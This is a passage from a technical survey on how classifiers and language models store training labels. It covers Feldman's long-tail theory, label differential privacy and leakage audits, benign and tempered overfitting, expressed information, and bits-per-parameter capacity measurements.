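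Across 169 encoders, this loss was relatively small. In the best recent ones, most of the error came from fitting the linear classifier on a limited number of examples. For the encoder in the counterexample, the loss on new images would be by far the largest source of error. But Dubois and colleagues trained only 14 of the 169 encoders themselves, and developers are unlikely to release an encoder that fails on new images.

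## Rare examples seen once: when storing a label helps

Most of the stored labels in the earlier cases were wrong, and storing them did not help a network label new images. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argued that accurate learning can depend on storing the labels of rare kinds of input that appear only once in the training set, such as a bird photographed from an unusual angle. If nothing else in the data reveals the label of such an image, a learner must either store the label or guess.

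Feldman treats the data as a mixture of subgroups with a "long tail". A few subgroups are common and very many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a large share of the data.

### A thousand examples from two kinds of subgroup

This example adapts one of Feldman's. Half of the data comes from 500 uncommon subgroups, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, and the other half comes from 500,000 outlier subgroups, each with a frequency of 1 in a million. Each subgroup has one correct label, 0 or 1, decided by a coin toss, so one subgroup's label gives no information about another's. The learner can recognise which subgroup an input belongs to, but does not know which subgroups are uncommon.

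In a training set of 1,000 examples, about 184 uncommon subgroups and 500 outliers appear exactly once. Another 132 uncommon subgroups appear more than once. The table compares four learners, which all guess when they have no stored label.

| Subgroups whose labels the learner stores | Label information, in bits | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| All that appear | 816 | 34.2% |
| Uncommon ones only | 316 | 34.2% |
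| Those that appear at least twice | 132 | 43.4% |
| None | 0 | 50.0% |

The second learner would use stored labels most efficiently, but nobody can build it, because a subgroup that has appeared once looks the same whether its frequency is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. A learner therefore has to store all 684 labels from subgroups seen once to gain the 9.2 points that separate the first learner from the third, though 500 of those labels are almost useless.

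Storing the label of an uncommon subgroup or of an outlier adds 1 bit of label information, but the first lowers the test error by 0.05 points and the second by 0.00005 points. Splitting label information into useful and noise parts doesn't separate the two cases, because all 816 bits are correct information about the unknown labelling rule. If we treat the rule as fixed, the inputs determine the labels, and label information is zero for all four learners.

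### What it costs to skip a label

Let α be the frequency of a randomly chosen subgroup. It appears exactly once among n examples with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so the average frequency of the subgroups that appear once is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Feldman proves that a learner's expected test error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least τ₁ for each example seen once that it mislabels. In the case above, τ₁ is 0.00027. A learner that guesses the 684 labels gets 342 of them wrong, so its expected test error is at least 342 × 0.00027, or 9.2 percentage points, above the lowest achievable.

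Feldman also calculates the extra error for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subgroups, 50,000 examples and ten classes, about 17 percent of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup. Guessing their labels adds about 7 percentage points to an optimal error of about 15 percent. The increase is negligible if no subgroup has a frequency near 1/n, where n is the number of examples, because much more common subgroups appear many times and much rarer ones hardly affect the test error.

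Storing a label can be the best choice even when some labels are wrong. If 10 percent of the labels in the two-frequency example were wrong at random, a label seen once would still be right nine times in ten. The best learner would therefore store all 684 labels seen once, including about 68 wrong ones. In a subgroup with many examples, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones, so the learner has no reason to memorise a wrong label.

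Real images almost never repeat exactly, so Feldman must also assume that what a classifier predicts for a training image carries over to other members of the same subgroup. He proves this for certain linear classifiers in high dimensions and considers it likely for neural networks.

### A score for each example

Feldman defines the memorisation score of example i as

P(classifier trained on S predicts yᵢ) − P(classifier trained on S without example i predicts yᵢ)

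Both probabilities are for the prediction on xᵢ, averaged over the randomness of training. For the learner that stores every label, the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for an example whose subgroup appears once. The score is zero for all other examples, because another example from the same subgroup supplies the label.

The average score over the 1,000 examples is 0.342, which equals the learner's generalisation gap. In general, the expected average score is the expected test error after training on n − 1 examples minus the expected training error on n. (Feldman's lemma prints this difference with the opposite sign.)

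The score's closest information counterpart is I(w; yᵢ | x, other labels), which measures how much information the weights contain about one label when all the inputs and every other label are known. In the two-frequency example, it is 1 bit wherever the score is 0.5 and zero elsewhere. For other learners, the two measures can differ completely.

| Learner | Average score | Information about one label, in bits |
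|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, noise-free labels from a fixed rule | 0.5 | 0 |
| Constant classifier that also keeps a list of coin-flip labels | 0 | 1 |
| Interpolator of coin-flip labels | 0.5 | 1 |

The lookup table answers 0 for any input it has not stored. Removing an example with label 1 therefore changes the table's answer for that input, so the score detects the failure to generalise that label information misses. The constant classifier is the opposite case, because every label can be recovered from its weights but its predictions don't depend on the labels.

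A high score does imply stored information if the label is a coin flip. A classifier trained without the example matches the label half the time, so an average score of m means that a classifier trained with the example matches it with probability ½ + m. The weights then hold at least 1 − h(½ + m) bits about the label, where h(p) is again the entropy of an event with probability p. For m = 0.25, that is 0.19 bits.

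### Scores on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on random subsets containing 70 percent of the data, 4,000 times for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 times for ImageNet. For each example, they compared the networks trained on it with those trained without it. This avoided retraining a network without each example in turn, which would take millions of runs.

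On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25. On ImageNet, about 32 percent scored at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6 points. The high-scoring images were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

Feldman and Zhang's stronger evidence is a set of 1,015 pairs of CIFAR-100 images, each made up of a memorised training image and a test image of the same class. In each pair, training on the first image raised accuracy on the second by at least 15 points. The pairs included 888 different test images, and 774 of these depended on a single training image. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the 888 test images from 72.1 to 45.4 percent. Overall accuracy fell by 2.5 points, and those 888 images accounted for nearly all of the drop.

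Part of this benefit comes from how the dataset was put together, since the pairs with the strongest influence were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80 percent of the influences were weaker, and most of those pairs were similar-looking images from different sources.

Feldman and Zhang also retrained just the last layer, using features from a network trained on all the labels. Only 38 images then scored above 0.25. The memorisation had not necessarily disappeared, because the features had already learned from the labels withheld from the last layer. The result suggests that most of the memorisation takes place in the features, where an encoder trained without labels cannot store any label information.

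Researchers have since found measures that need less computation. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*. It counts how often a network classifies an example correctly during a single training run, and its rank correlation with a related score that requires many runs is 0.85. They criticise current approaches for treating unusual but valid examples like noise. The two are hard to separate when a subgroup has only one example, for the reason Feldman gives.

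### Label differential privacy

Storing a label can be harmful even if it improves accuracy, because the label may be private. An advertising network may know who saw an advertisement, for example, while only the advertiser knows who bought the product. Label differential privacy guarantees that changing any one label barely changes the distribution of the trained weights. As Malek, Mironov and colleagues (2021) define it in *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy*, an algorithm is ε-label-private if

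P(w ∈ W | S) ≤ e^ε · P(w ∈ W | S′)

for every set W of possible weights and any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one label. At ε = 0 the weights cannot depend on the labels at all. A weaker version adds a small constant δ to the right side.

The oldest method, randomised response, changes labels before training begins. With k classes, it keeps each label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) and otherwise replaces it with a random other label. Randomised response with ε = 0.81 would produce MNIST labels of which 80 percent are wrong, as in the noisy dataset. The original labels therefore have that level of protection in any network trained on the dataset, even one that memorises every noisy label.

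Label privacy also limits label information. Suppose the labels are independent of one another given the inputs.

1. Fix the inputs and all labels except the i-th. Each setting of the weights is at most e^ε times as probable under the actual i-th label as under any other, and hence at most e^ε times as probable as on average over the possible labels.
2. I(w; yᵢ | x, other labels) is the average logarithm of this last ratio, so it is at most ε nats.
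3. The chain rule splits I(w; y | x) into one term per label, each for an observer who knows only the earlier labels. Because the labels are independent, also telling the observer the later ones cannot make a term smaller.

Together these steps give

I(w; y | x) ≤ Σ I(w; yᵢ | x, other labels) ≤ nε

The cap of nε holds for dependent labels too, because changing all n labels one after another multiplies a probability by at most e^(nε).

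The cap is useless if ε exceeds the label noise per example, which is 0.69 nats for coin flips. If the flips are independent, there is a tighter limit. The odds on each label start at 1 to 1, and the weights can shift them by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 1, nobody can infer a label with more than 73 percent confidence, so the weights hold at most 0.16 bits per label. The bound on the difference in accuracy between recorded and fresh labels is then 0.24, close to the largest possible difference of 0.23.

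Low label information does not guarantee label privacy. A learner that stores one person's yes-or-no answer and ignores everyone else's holds at most 1 bit of label information, but it does not satisfy label differential privacy for any finite ε.

### The price for rare subgroups

In the two-frequency example, a learner with ε = 1 can predict the label of a subgroup seen once with at most 73 percent accuracy. The limit rises to 88 percent for a subgroup seen twice and 95 percent for one seen three times. The lost accuracy on the 184 uncommon subgroups seen once adds at least 4.9 percentage points to the test error.

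Feldman calculates the loss of accuracy from a privacy guarantee with ε = 1.79, for ten classes and 5,000 subgroups with Zipf frequencies. The loss is at least 1.5 percentage points with 50,000 examples and at least 3.5 with 10,000. If a dataset combines a large and a small population of this kind, the small one loses more than twice as much accuracy under the same guarantee.

How much label privacy harms learning also depends on the method. Randomised response at ε = 1 keeps 23 percent of labels with ten classes but only 2.7 percent with 100. *On Theoretical Limits of Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (2025) gives a lower bound on excess risk for any method that randomises each label before the learner receives it. For ε below 1, the bound is the usual one with the number of examples multiplied by ε², so at ε = 0.1 a learner needs about 100 times as many examples.

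RRWithPrior, a variant of randomised response, outputs only the most common classes and so discards the labels of rare ones. In *BlockRR*, Liu and Ding (2026) consider it unsuitable where accuracy on every class matters. Their alternative can still output rare classes, and for ε up to 3 it balanced overall and per-class accuracy better on versions of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes.

### Testing how much labels leak

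Malek and colleagues' method ALIBI adds random noise to each label once, before training. During training, it repeatedly combines the noisy label with the network's current prediction to estimate the true label. On CIFAR-10 it reached 94.0 percent accuracy at ε = 8.0, 84.2 percent at 2.1 and 71.0 percent at 1.0.

Their other method, PATE-FM, trains many teacher networks on separate portions of the labels and gives a student only noisy majority votes. All the networks also learn from the unlabelled images. PATE-FM reached 93.7 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1.6, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

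These values of ε are upper limits, so the actual leakage may be lower. To measure it, Malek and colleagues gave 1,000 training images wrong labels. An attacker who saw the network's predictions had to choose between the label used in training and another wrong label. If the attacker is right with probability a, then ε must be at least log(a/(1 − a)), ignoring δ.

The test compared two CIFAR-100 networks with about 70 percent accuracy. It gave 2.8 to 3.5 for ALIBI, whose guarantee was 6.3, and 0.4 to 1.0 for PATE-FM, whose guarantee was 715. PATE-FM appeared to memorise fewer labels despite its far weaker guarantee, though a better attack could change this result.

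In *BLIA*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test without label privacy, using coin flips to set 2 percent of the training labels. Comparing a film-review classifier's output with a threshold recovered 98 percent of these labels, so its weights held at least 0.86 bits about each on average. The attack recovered only 53.6 percent from a CIFAR-10 network, but that network's weights could have held much more information about the labels, because the attack uses only the predictions.

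Changing training labels is impractical in large commercial systems. In *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*, Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2025) leave the training labels unchanged and show the attacker each input with either its real label or one drawn from another model's predictions. For CIFAR-10 networks, the estimates of ε were 2.1 to 2.5 when trained without privacy protection and 0.4 to 0.9 when trained with a privacy guarantee of ε = 1. The method overestimates leakage if the attacker can tell the substitute labels from the real ones without using the network.

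### Memorising irrelevant details of the inputs

The label of a rare subgroup takes only a few bits to store, but recognising its new members can take far more. Feldman and colleagues study a problem, introduced by Brown and co-authors in 2021, in which each input is a list of d bits. A subgroup fixes about √d of these bits, and the rest are random.

A learner that has seen only one d-bit example from a subgroup cannot tell which bits the subgroup fixes, so it has to store a number of bits proportional to d, most of them irrelevant. If d is 10,000, only about 100 of the bits matter. A label that names one of 1,000 subgroups adds at most 10 bits. Brown and co-authors proved that every accurate learner in such a problem must memorise a constant fraction of its entire training data.

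Feldman and colleagues show that each additional example of a subgroup cuts the required input information, I(w; x), to roughly a quarter of its previous value, because a bit that differs between two members cannot be one of the bits fixed for that subgroup. In a mixture of many subgroups, those with the fewest examples therefore require the most memorisation each.

Label privacy does not protect against this kind of memorisation. An algorithm that ignores the labels satisfies label privacy with ε = 0, even if it copies every training image into its weights.

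## Classifiers that store the same labels and generalise differently

A stored wrong label does harm only if it affects predictions on new inputs. Nikolaou shows this with a small artificial task on which five learners store almost the same amount of label noise but have test errors from 15 to 28 percent.

### The task and the five learners

Each input consists of a number Z from 0 to 7 and 16 irrelevant random bits. The correct label is 1 if Z is at least 4 and 0 otherwise. The recorded label is wrong with probability 0.2 when Z is even and 0.1 when Z is odd, so no classifier can predict recorded labels with an error below 15 percent. A classifier's excess risk is its error on new examples minus this minimum.

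The label noise per example is

½ · h(0.2) + ½ · h(0.1) = ½ · (0.722 + 0.469) = 0.595 bits

A training set of 4,096 examples contains about 2,440 bits of label noise, and an interpolator has to store all of it. The five learners come very close to interpolating. They make four or five unavoidable errors because a few inputs occur twice in the training set with different labels. With that many errors, the theorem on training errors requires the weights to hold at least 2,390 bits of label information.

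| Learner | Expressed information, in bits | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| 1-nearest-neighbour | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Decision tree, full depth | 0.660 | 0.131 |

Expressed information, defined below, measures how much a learner's predictions vary from one training set to another.

### Two rules for the same stored examples

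Memorise-and-smooth and 1-nearest-neighbour both keep the whole training set and return the stored label for any input in it. They differ only in how they treat other inputs.

Memorise-and-smooth takes a majority vote among the training examples with the same Z. There are about 512 of these, and on average at most a fifth are mislabelled, so the vote is practically always right. A wrong label can affect a prediction only if the new input exactly matches a stored one. With 524,288 possible inputs, this happens 0.8 percent of the time, which gives an excess risk of about 0.0008.

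The 1-nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the most similar training example. If that example has the same Z as the new input and Z is even, the copied label and the new example's recorded label are each wrong with probability 0.2, so they disagree with probability 2 · 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.32. If Z is odd, they disagree with probability 0.18. If Z always matched, the average error would be 25 percent and the excess risk would be 0.10. The measured excess risk is 0.125 because the most similar example sometimes has a different Z.

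### Why measures of stored information miss the difference

These two learners can store the same data and differ only in the fixed rule that reads it. Any measure of how much the trained model reveals about its training set must then be equal for both. If they store the examples in order, the full information I(w; S) is about 80,000 bits for each. Supersample CMI, which measures how well an observer can tell the training examples from unused ones, is almost at its maximum of 4,096 bits for both.

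Nikolaou's floor for the Xu–Raginsky bound of any interpolator is 0.45 on this task. Nikolaou also derives a floor for supersample CMI, which is 0.011 nats per example here. The floor holds because an interpolator's generalisation gap equals its test error, which is at least 15 percent, and a smaller CMI would imply a smaller gap. Supersample CMI therefore grows in proportion to the size of the training set, as label information does, even for an interpolator whose excess risk vanishes.

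Supersample CMI may still differ between interpolators despite this lower bound. Versions computed from predictions can distinguish the two learners, because an observer who knows the labels can often tell which example in a pair was left out of training by seeing which one the learner gets wrong. But these versions rely on errors on held-out labels, much as ordinary validation does.

### Expressed information

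To measure what reaches new predictions, Nikolaou fixes a new input x and imagines retraining the learner many times, each time on a fresh training set. The expressed information at x is the entropy of the resulting predictions:

V(x) = H(prediction at x)

It is zero if every training set leads to the same prediction, and at most 1 bit for two classes. It also equals the mutual information between the prediction and everything random in training, including the random seed.

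The learner's most frequent prediction at x is its modal prediction. Let π be the probability that a retrained copy departs from it. With two classes, V(x) = h(π), so each of V(x) and π determines the other. The margin is the difference between the probabilities of the two labels at x. The excess risk at x is then exactly

margin · π, if the modal prediction is the more likely label

margin · (1 − π), if it is the less likely label

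Nikolaou calls the second situation modal bias. Averaging over inputs gives the learner's total excess risk. With more than two classes, expressed information and modal bias give only upper and lower bounds on the excess risk.

For example, an input with Z = 6 has correct label 1, and its recorded label is 1 with probability 0.8, so the margin is 0.6. The table assumes that the nearest neighbour also has Z = 6.

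| Learner | Probability of predicting 0 | Expressed information, in bits | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.0016 | 0.017 | 0.0009 |
| 1-nearest-neighbour | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Always predicts 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The second row agrees with the earlier calculation, where the error was 0.32 and the lowest possible error was 0.20. The last learner's prediction expresses no label information because it never changes, but it is wrong, so this learner has the highest excess risk.

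Nikolaou acknowledges that the two-class formula restates an older decomposition of classification error into bias and variance. Using entropy instead of π adds no accuracy, but it puts the variation in predictions into the same units as label information. Entropy is also harder to estimate from a few retrainings, which give values that are too low on average. For memorise-and-smooth, an exact calculation over all inputs gives 0.013 bits, about twice the value in the first table.

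Expressed information counts variation from the training inputs and the random seed as well as from the labels. The chain rule isolates the part due to labels:

I(prediction at x; training labels | training inputs)

This quantity is 0.72 bits for 1-nearest-neighbour and 0.006 bits for memorise-and-smooth at the input with Z = 6. It is the closest counterpart of I(w; y | x) for a single prediction. Nikolaou suggests calling it label-expressed information, but has not yet proved a matching decomposition of excess risk.

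### Storing more and expressing less

Averaging can reduce expression while increasing storage. Suppose 25 copies of the 1-nearest-neighbour rule each train on their own 4,096 examples and then vote. Together they hold 25 times as much label information as one copy. At the input with Z = 6, each copy is wrong with probability 0.2, but the majority is wrong with probability 0.0004, so the excess risk falls from 0.12 to 0.0002.

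A random forest uses the same effect within one training set by averaging trees that differ. In Nikolaou's experiment, averaging reduced excess risk from 0.131 for a single tree to 0.005. Averaging does not help where the trees' most common prediction is wrong, because it makes the wrong label more likely to win the vote.

Linear regression can make stored noise harmless in another way. With more features than examples, many weight vectors fit every training label exactly. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, studied the shortest of these vectors. They proved that, up to a constant factor, label noise adds the following amount to its squared error on new inputs:

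noise variance · (k/n + n/R)

Here k is the number of directions in which the inputs vary strongly, and R is the effective number of remaining, weaker directions. If the inputs vary equally in all the weaker directions, R is their actual number. With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and a million equally weak ones, the result is 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011 times the noise variance. With only 10,000 weak directions, it is 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11 times the noise variance.

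The fit stores the noise mostly in the weak directions, along which new inputs hardly vary, so the noise has little effect on predictions. The total variance of the weak directions must also be small compared with the number of examples, or the fit can distort the signal. The label information is infinite in all these cases, because the labels are real numbers and the weights reproduce them exactly.

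Nikolaou fits the artificial task with random features and 512 training examples, and shows that performance can change while storage stays constant. With 528 features, barely enough to fit every label, the excess risk was 0.33 and the expressed information was 0.98 bits. With 4,096 features, the excess risk fell to 0.099 and the expressed information to 0.57 bits.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

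Bartlett and colleagues use "benign overfitting" to describe interpolation of noisy labels that still gives near-optimal predictions. Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation", because "overfitting" already suggests poor generalisation.

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learners by their expected test error as the training set grows without limit. A learner is benign if its error approaches the lowest possible, catastrophic if it approaches chance level, and tempered if it approaches a value in between. In regression, a learner is catastrophic if its squared error grows without limit.

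They derived all three outcomes for kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity of a new input to the training inputs. The kernel is the function that measures this similarity, and its eigenvalues describe how readily it fits different patterns. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the squared error of an interpolating fit approaches α times the noise variance as the training set grows. For the Laplace kernel in d dimensions, this limit exceeds the noise variance by 1/d of that variance. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall much faster, and an interpolating fit with it is catastrophic. Adding a fixed penalty on complexity makes either kernel benign. The derivation relies on approximations from statistical physics, but simulations agreed with it.

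Nikolaou redefines the three classes using expressed information. In benign interpolators, both expressed information and modal bias vanish. Tempered ones keep some expressed information but no modal bias, and catastrophic ones keep some modal bias. If an interpolator's modal prediction stays wrong on 1 percent of inputs but it is otherwise optimal, Nikolaou classes it as catastrophic, while Mallinar and colleagues class it as tempered.

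Benign overfitting usually requires many dimensions. Memorise-and-smooth is benign only if the number of irrelevant bits grows with the training set. If that number stayed at 16, 63 percent of new inputs would match a stored one once the training set reached 524,288 examples. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all work on benign overfitting in neural networks assumes many more dimensions than examples, and studies data of fixed dimension instead. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) finds that whether overfitting is benign can also differ between Gaussian and other data when the fit minimises a measure of weight size other than ordinary length.

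### What neural networks do with stored labels

Mallinar and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the training labels. When the network fit every training label, including the flipped ones, its error on correctly labelled test images levelled off above zero as the training set grew. The error roughly equalled the share of flipped labels, so flipping 20 percent of the labels led to an error of about 20 percent. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule behaves the same way, because it copies wrong labels as often as they occur in the training set.

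On images of the digits 0 and 1 from SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, networks came close to zero error even with many flipped labels when training was stopped at the best moment. When trained until they fit every training label, the same networks showed tempered overfitting. *Deep lifts* (2026) gives a theoretical guarantee of the tempered kind, in which the upper bound on the error grows in proportion to the share of corrupted labels for a fixed number of examples.

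More data does not always help an interpolating network. On Nikolaou's artificial task, a small network's excess risk rose from 0.051 with 256 examples to 0.075 with 4,096, while its expressed information rose from 0.35 to 0.47 bits.

Larger networks can memorise random labels with less harm to generalisation. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs, plus 1,400 images of automobiles with coin-flip labels. A network that fits all the automobile labels must hold at least 1,400 bits of label information. Smaller or shallower networks became worse at telling cats from dogs as they fitted these labels. Larger, deeper convolutional networks reached their best test error after fitting all of them, and hardly deteriorated afterwards.

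The result was similar when Boncoraglio and Zdeborová gave random labels to cats and dogs instead of automobiles, which suggests that the earlier result didn't arise just because labels stored for automobiles don't matter for cats and dogs.

This does not make the large networks benign in the sense of Mallinar and colleagues, which requires the final error to approach the lowest possible error as the data grows. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová compared different moments of training on 7,000 images. A network can perform best when it interpolates and still have excess risk.

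The same paper also analyses a kernel model in which one component learns the general rule and another provides the capacity to fit random labels. The relative strength of the two components determines whether early stopping helps. At one critical ratio, the fully interpolating model has the lowest test error that any kernel considered in the paper reaches at any point in training. The analysis does not explain how a network would learn features with this balance.

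### Choosing a classifier without validation labels

If expressed information determines excess risk, it should also help us choose between classifiers. Nikolaou trains two copies of each candidate on separate halves of the data and estimates expressed information from how often the copies disagree on unlabelled inputs. He then picks the candidate with the lowest estimate. At the input with Z = 6, two independent copies disagree 32 percent of the time for 1-nearest-neighbour and 0.3 percent for memorise-and-smooth.

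The main experiment covered 225 cases, combining 15 datasets of at most 2,000 examples each with three kinds of label noise and five random seeds. The candidates were six learners designed to interpolate. Regret is the chosen classifier's error on correctly labelled test data minus that of the best candidate. Processor time is measured relative to ordinary holdout validation, which trains on 80 percent of the data and validates on the rest.

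| Selection method | Average regret, in points | Best candidate chosen | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout validation | 1.36 | 156 of 225 | 1.00 |
| 2-fold cross-validation | 0.98 | 164 | 1.24 |
| Supersample CMI, from losses | 0.80 | 163 | 1.24 |
| 5-fold cross-validation | 0.56 | 177 | 4.99 |
| Expressed information, two halves | 0.55 | 181 | 1.25 |
| Expressed information, five overlapping folds | 1.01 | 173 | 5.05 |
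| Consensus criterion, two halves | 0.33 | 187 | 2.39 |

Choosing at random gave a regret of 8.5 points. The method with two halves matched 5-fold cross-validation with a quarter of the computation and no validation labels. The consensus criterion also estimates modal bias, by comparing each candidate's predictions with the majority prediction of 19 learners.

Using five overlapping folds was worse despite training more models. Each training example is in four of the five training sets, so most of the models have memorised the same wrong labels and agree. This hides the variation that the method needs to measure.

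The two-halves method also fails when the candidates include rigid learners, such as heavily regularised linear models. Their predictions hardly change between training sets, even where those predictions are wrong. With all 19 learners as candidates, its regret rose to 7.5 points, compared with 2.0 for 5-fold cross-validation.

Asymmetric label noise causes a third failure. In two-class datasets, Nikolaou flipped label 0 to 1 with probability 0.4 and label 1 to 0 with probability 0.05. The recorded label is then more likely to be 1 than 0 wherever the true label has more than an 18 percent chance of being 1. Learners that fit the recorded labels well shift their boundary in the same way, so their copies agree on wrong predictions. Validation on equally noisy labels doesn't reveal the error either. Under this kind of noise, the two-halves method had a regret of 1.21 points, compared with 1.00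 for 5-fold cross-validation.

All of these datasets were small, and so were the networks among the candidates. Nikolaou has not tested the method on large deep networks.

### Does less label information mean better generalisation?

Harutyunyan and colleagues titled part of their paper "Decreasing I(w; y | x) Improves Generalization". Whether that is true depends on what "generalisation" means. For example, a version of memorise-and-smooth could discard the table and keep only the eight majority votes, one for each value of Z.

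| Learner | Label information, in bits | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight majority votes | about 0 | 15% | 15% |
| The same votes plus the table | about 2,440 | 0.1% | 15.1% |
| 1-nearest-neighbour | about 2,440 | 0.1% | 27.5% |
| Always predicts 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The eight votes hold almost no label information because they are the same for practically every training set drawn from a fixed data distribution. Discarding the table removes nearly all the label information and closes a generalisation gap of 15 points, but almost entirely by raising the training error rather than lowering the test error. The last row shows that a classifier can hold little label information and still be inaccurate.

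Limiting the label information in the weights can still improve accuracy when a network would otherwise express that information in its predictions. The label-expressed information in a prediction cannot exceed the label information in the weights, so weights that hold none cannot pass on any individual wrong labels. But the limit is crude, because a two-class prediction can express at most 1 bit. Once the weights hold even a few bits, the limit no longer guarantees that any particular prediction is unaffected.

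In the networks trained on heavily corrupted MNIST labels, the memorised labels did affect test predictions. Baygorrea and Gomes's network ended with a test accuracy of 20 percent, the same as a classifier that predicts a fresh noisy label for every image. Preventing memorisation could therefore improve accuracy a lot, which may explain why LIMIT helped. Harutyunyan later similarly wrote that memorising noisy labels does little harm in some specific settings but significantly degrades test performance in typical deep learning.

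Nikolaou's selection experiment also suggests that avoiding interpolation is often sensible. In 85 percent of cases, the most accurate of the 19 learners had a training error above 1 percent. The most accurate learner was most often a support vector machine with moderate regularisation, which does not fit every noisy label.

The large networks of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová are an exception. Stopping training before these networks had stored the 1,400 random labels would have reduced their label information without visibly improving their test error.

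## Language models trained on random strings: counting stored bits at scale

A language model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it, so the token is the label and the preceding text is the input. Some labels are unpredictable, such as the digits of a phone number on a web page. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much unpredictable text a model can store by training models on random tokens, so that the preceding text gave no information about the next token.

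### Unintended memorisation

Morris and colleagues divide the information that the weights hold about a training set into two parts. Generalisation is information about the process that generates the data, θ. Unintended memorisation is what the weights reveal about the training set to someone who already knows that process:

I(w; S | θ) = H(S | θ) − H(S | w, θ)

This resembles I(w; y | x, θ), the overfitting term in the decomposition of cross-entropy, but it covers whole sequences instead of labels alone. Text can't be separated into inputs and labels the way an image dataset can, because each token is a label for the text before it and part of the input for the tokens after it. Someone who had every input would already know every token except the last one in each sequence. One can instead add up the information the weights hold about each token given the tokens before it, which by the chain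 rule equals the information they hold about the whole sequence.

The definition averages over training runs, and nobody knows θ for real text. To get a number for one trained model, Morris and colleagues replace entropies with code lengths. A model that gives a sequence the probability p can compress it to about log₂(1/p) bits. A reference model r, which is large and trained on much more data, takes the place of θ. The number of bits that the weights store about a sequence s is then

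max(0, log₂ p_w(s) − log₂ p_r(s))

If the reference model needs 250 bits to encode a sequence and the trained model needs 180, the trained model has stored 70 bits of information about it. If the trained model needs 270, the count is zero, because the reference model gives the shorter code.

Unlike I(w; y | x), this count needs only one trained model and a reference. It includes only information that shows up in the model's predictions, so it would be zero if the training text were stored only in weights the model never uses.

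### Converting a loss into stored bits

For their main experiment, Morris and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture and about 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token therefore contained log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and a sequence 704 bits. This data needs no reference model, because the true distribution is uniform:

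stored bits = 11 · number of tokens − total loss in bits

This is the same floor on stored noise that the decomposition gave for random CIFAR-10 labels.

One of the models had about 667,000 parameters and trained on 4,096 sequences, which contain 262,144 tokens and 2.88 million bits. A model that guesses uniformly has a loss of 7.62 nats, or 11 bits, per token. If training lowers this to 1.57 nats, or 2.26 bits, the model has stored 11 − 2.26 = 8.74 bits per token. That makes 2.29 million bits in total, or 3.4 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues report the same total for this model.

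Models completely memorised datasets that were small enough for their size. As the datasets grew, the total number of stored bits levelled off, and Morris and colleagues took each model's highest total as its capacity. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision raised it by only 9 percent.

Beyond that point, the model stores less of each sequence as the dataset grows. At a capacity of 2.4 million bits, a model trained on a million sequences can hold an average of 2.4 of the 704 bits in each. With several million sequences, the total stored was still below the plateau after a million training steps. Morris and colleagues expected it to rise with longer training.

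The small AlexNet that fitted random CIFAR-10 labels was probably far below such a limit, since it needed less than a tenth of a bit per weight.

### Other counts of bits per parameter

Capacity depends on the task and on what counts as stored. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained models on random facts, each linking two entities, and looked for the smallest model that learned every fact. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) gave random labels to short inputs and counted only the bits in the labels, so their measure is the closest to I(w; y | x). *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) covers adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the pretrained model stays fixed.

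| Source | What the model had to learn | Bits per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random 704-bit sequences | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Basareh and colleagues | At least 1,560 random facts, without any mistakes | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random 704-bit sequences, with an adapter | 2.00 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels for short inputs | 0.785 |

Basareh and colleagues report that the number of facts a model can learn grows exponentially with its width, the length of the vector that represents each token. The number of bits stored per parameter need not grow too, because the table of token vectors gets larger as the number of entities increases. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits. The smallest model that learned it had about 321,000 parameters, 99 percent of them in that table.

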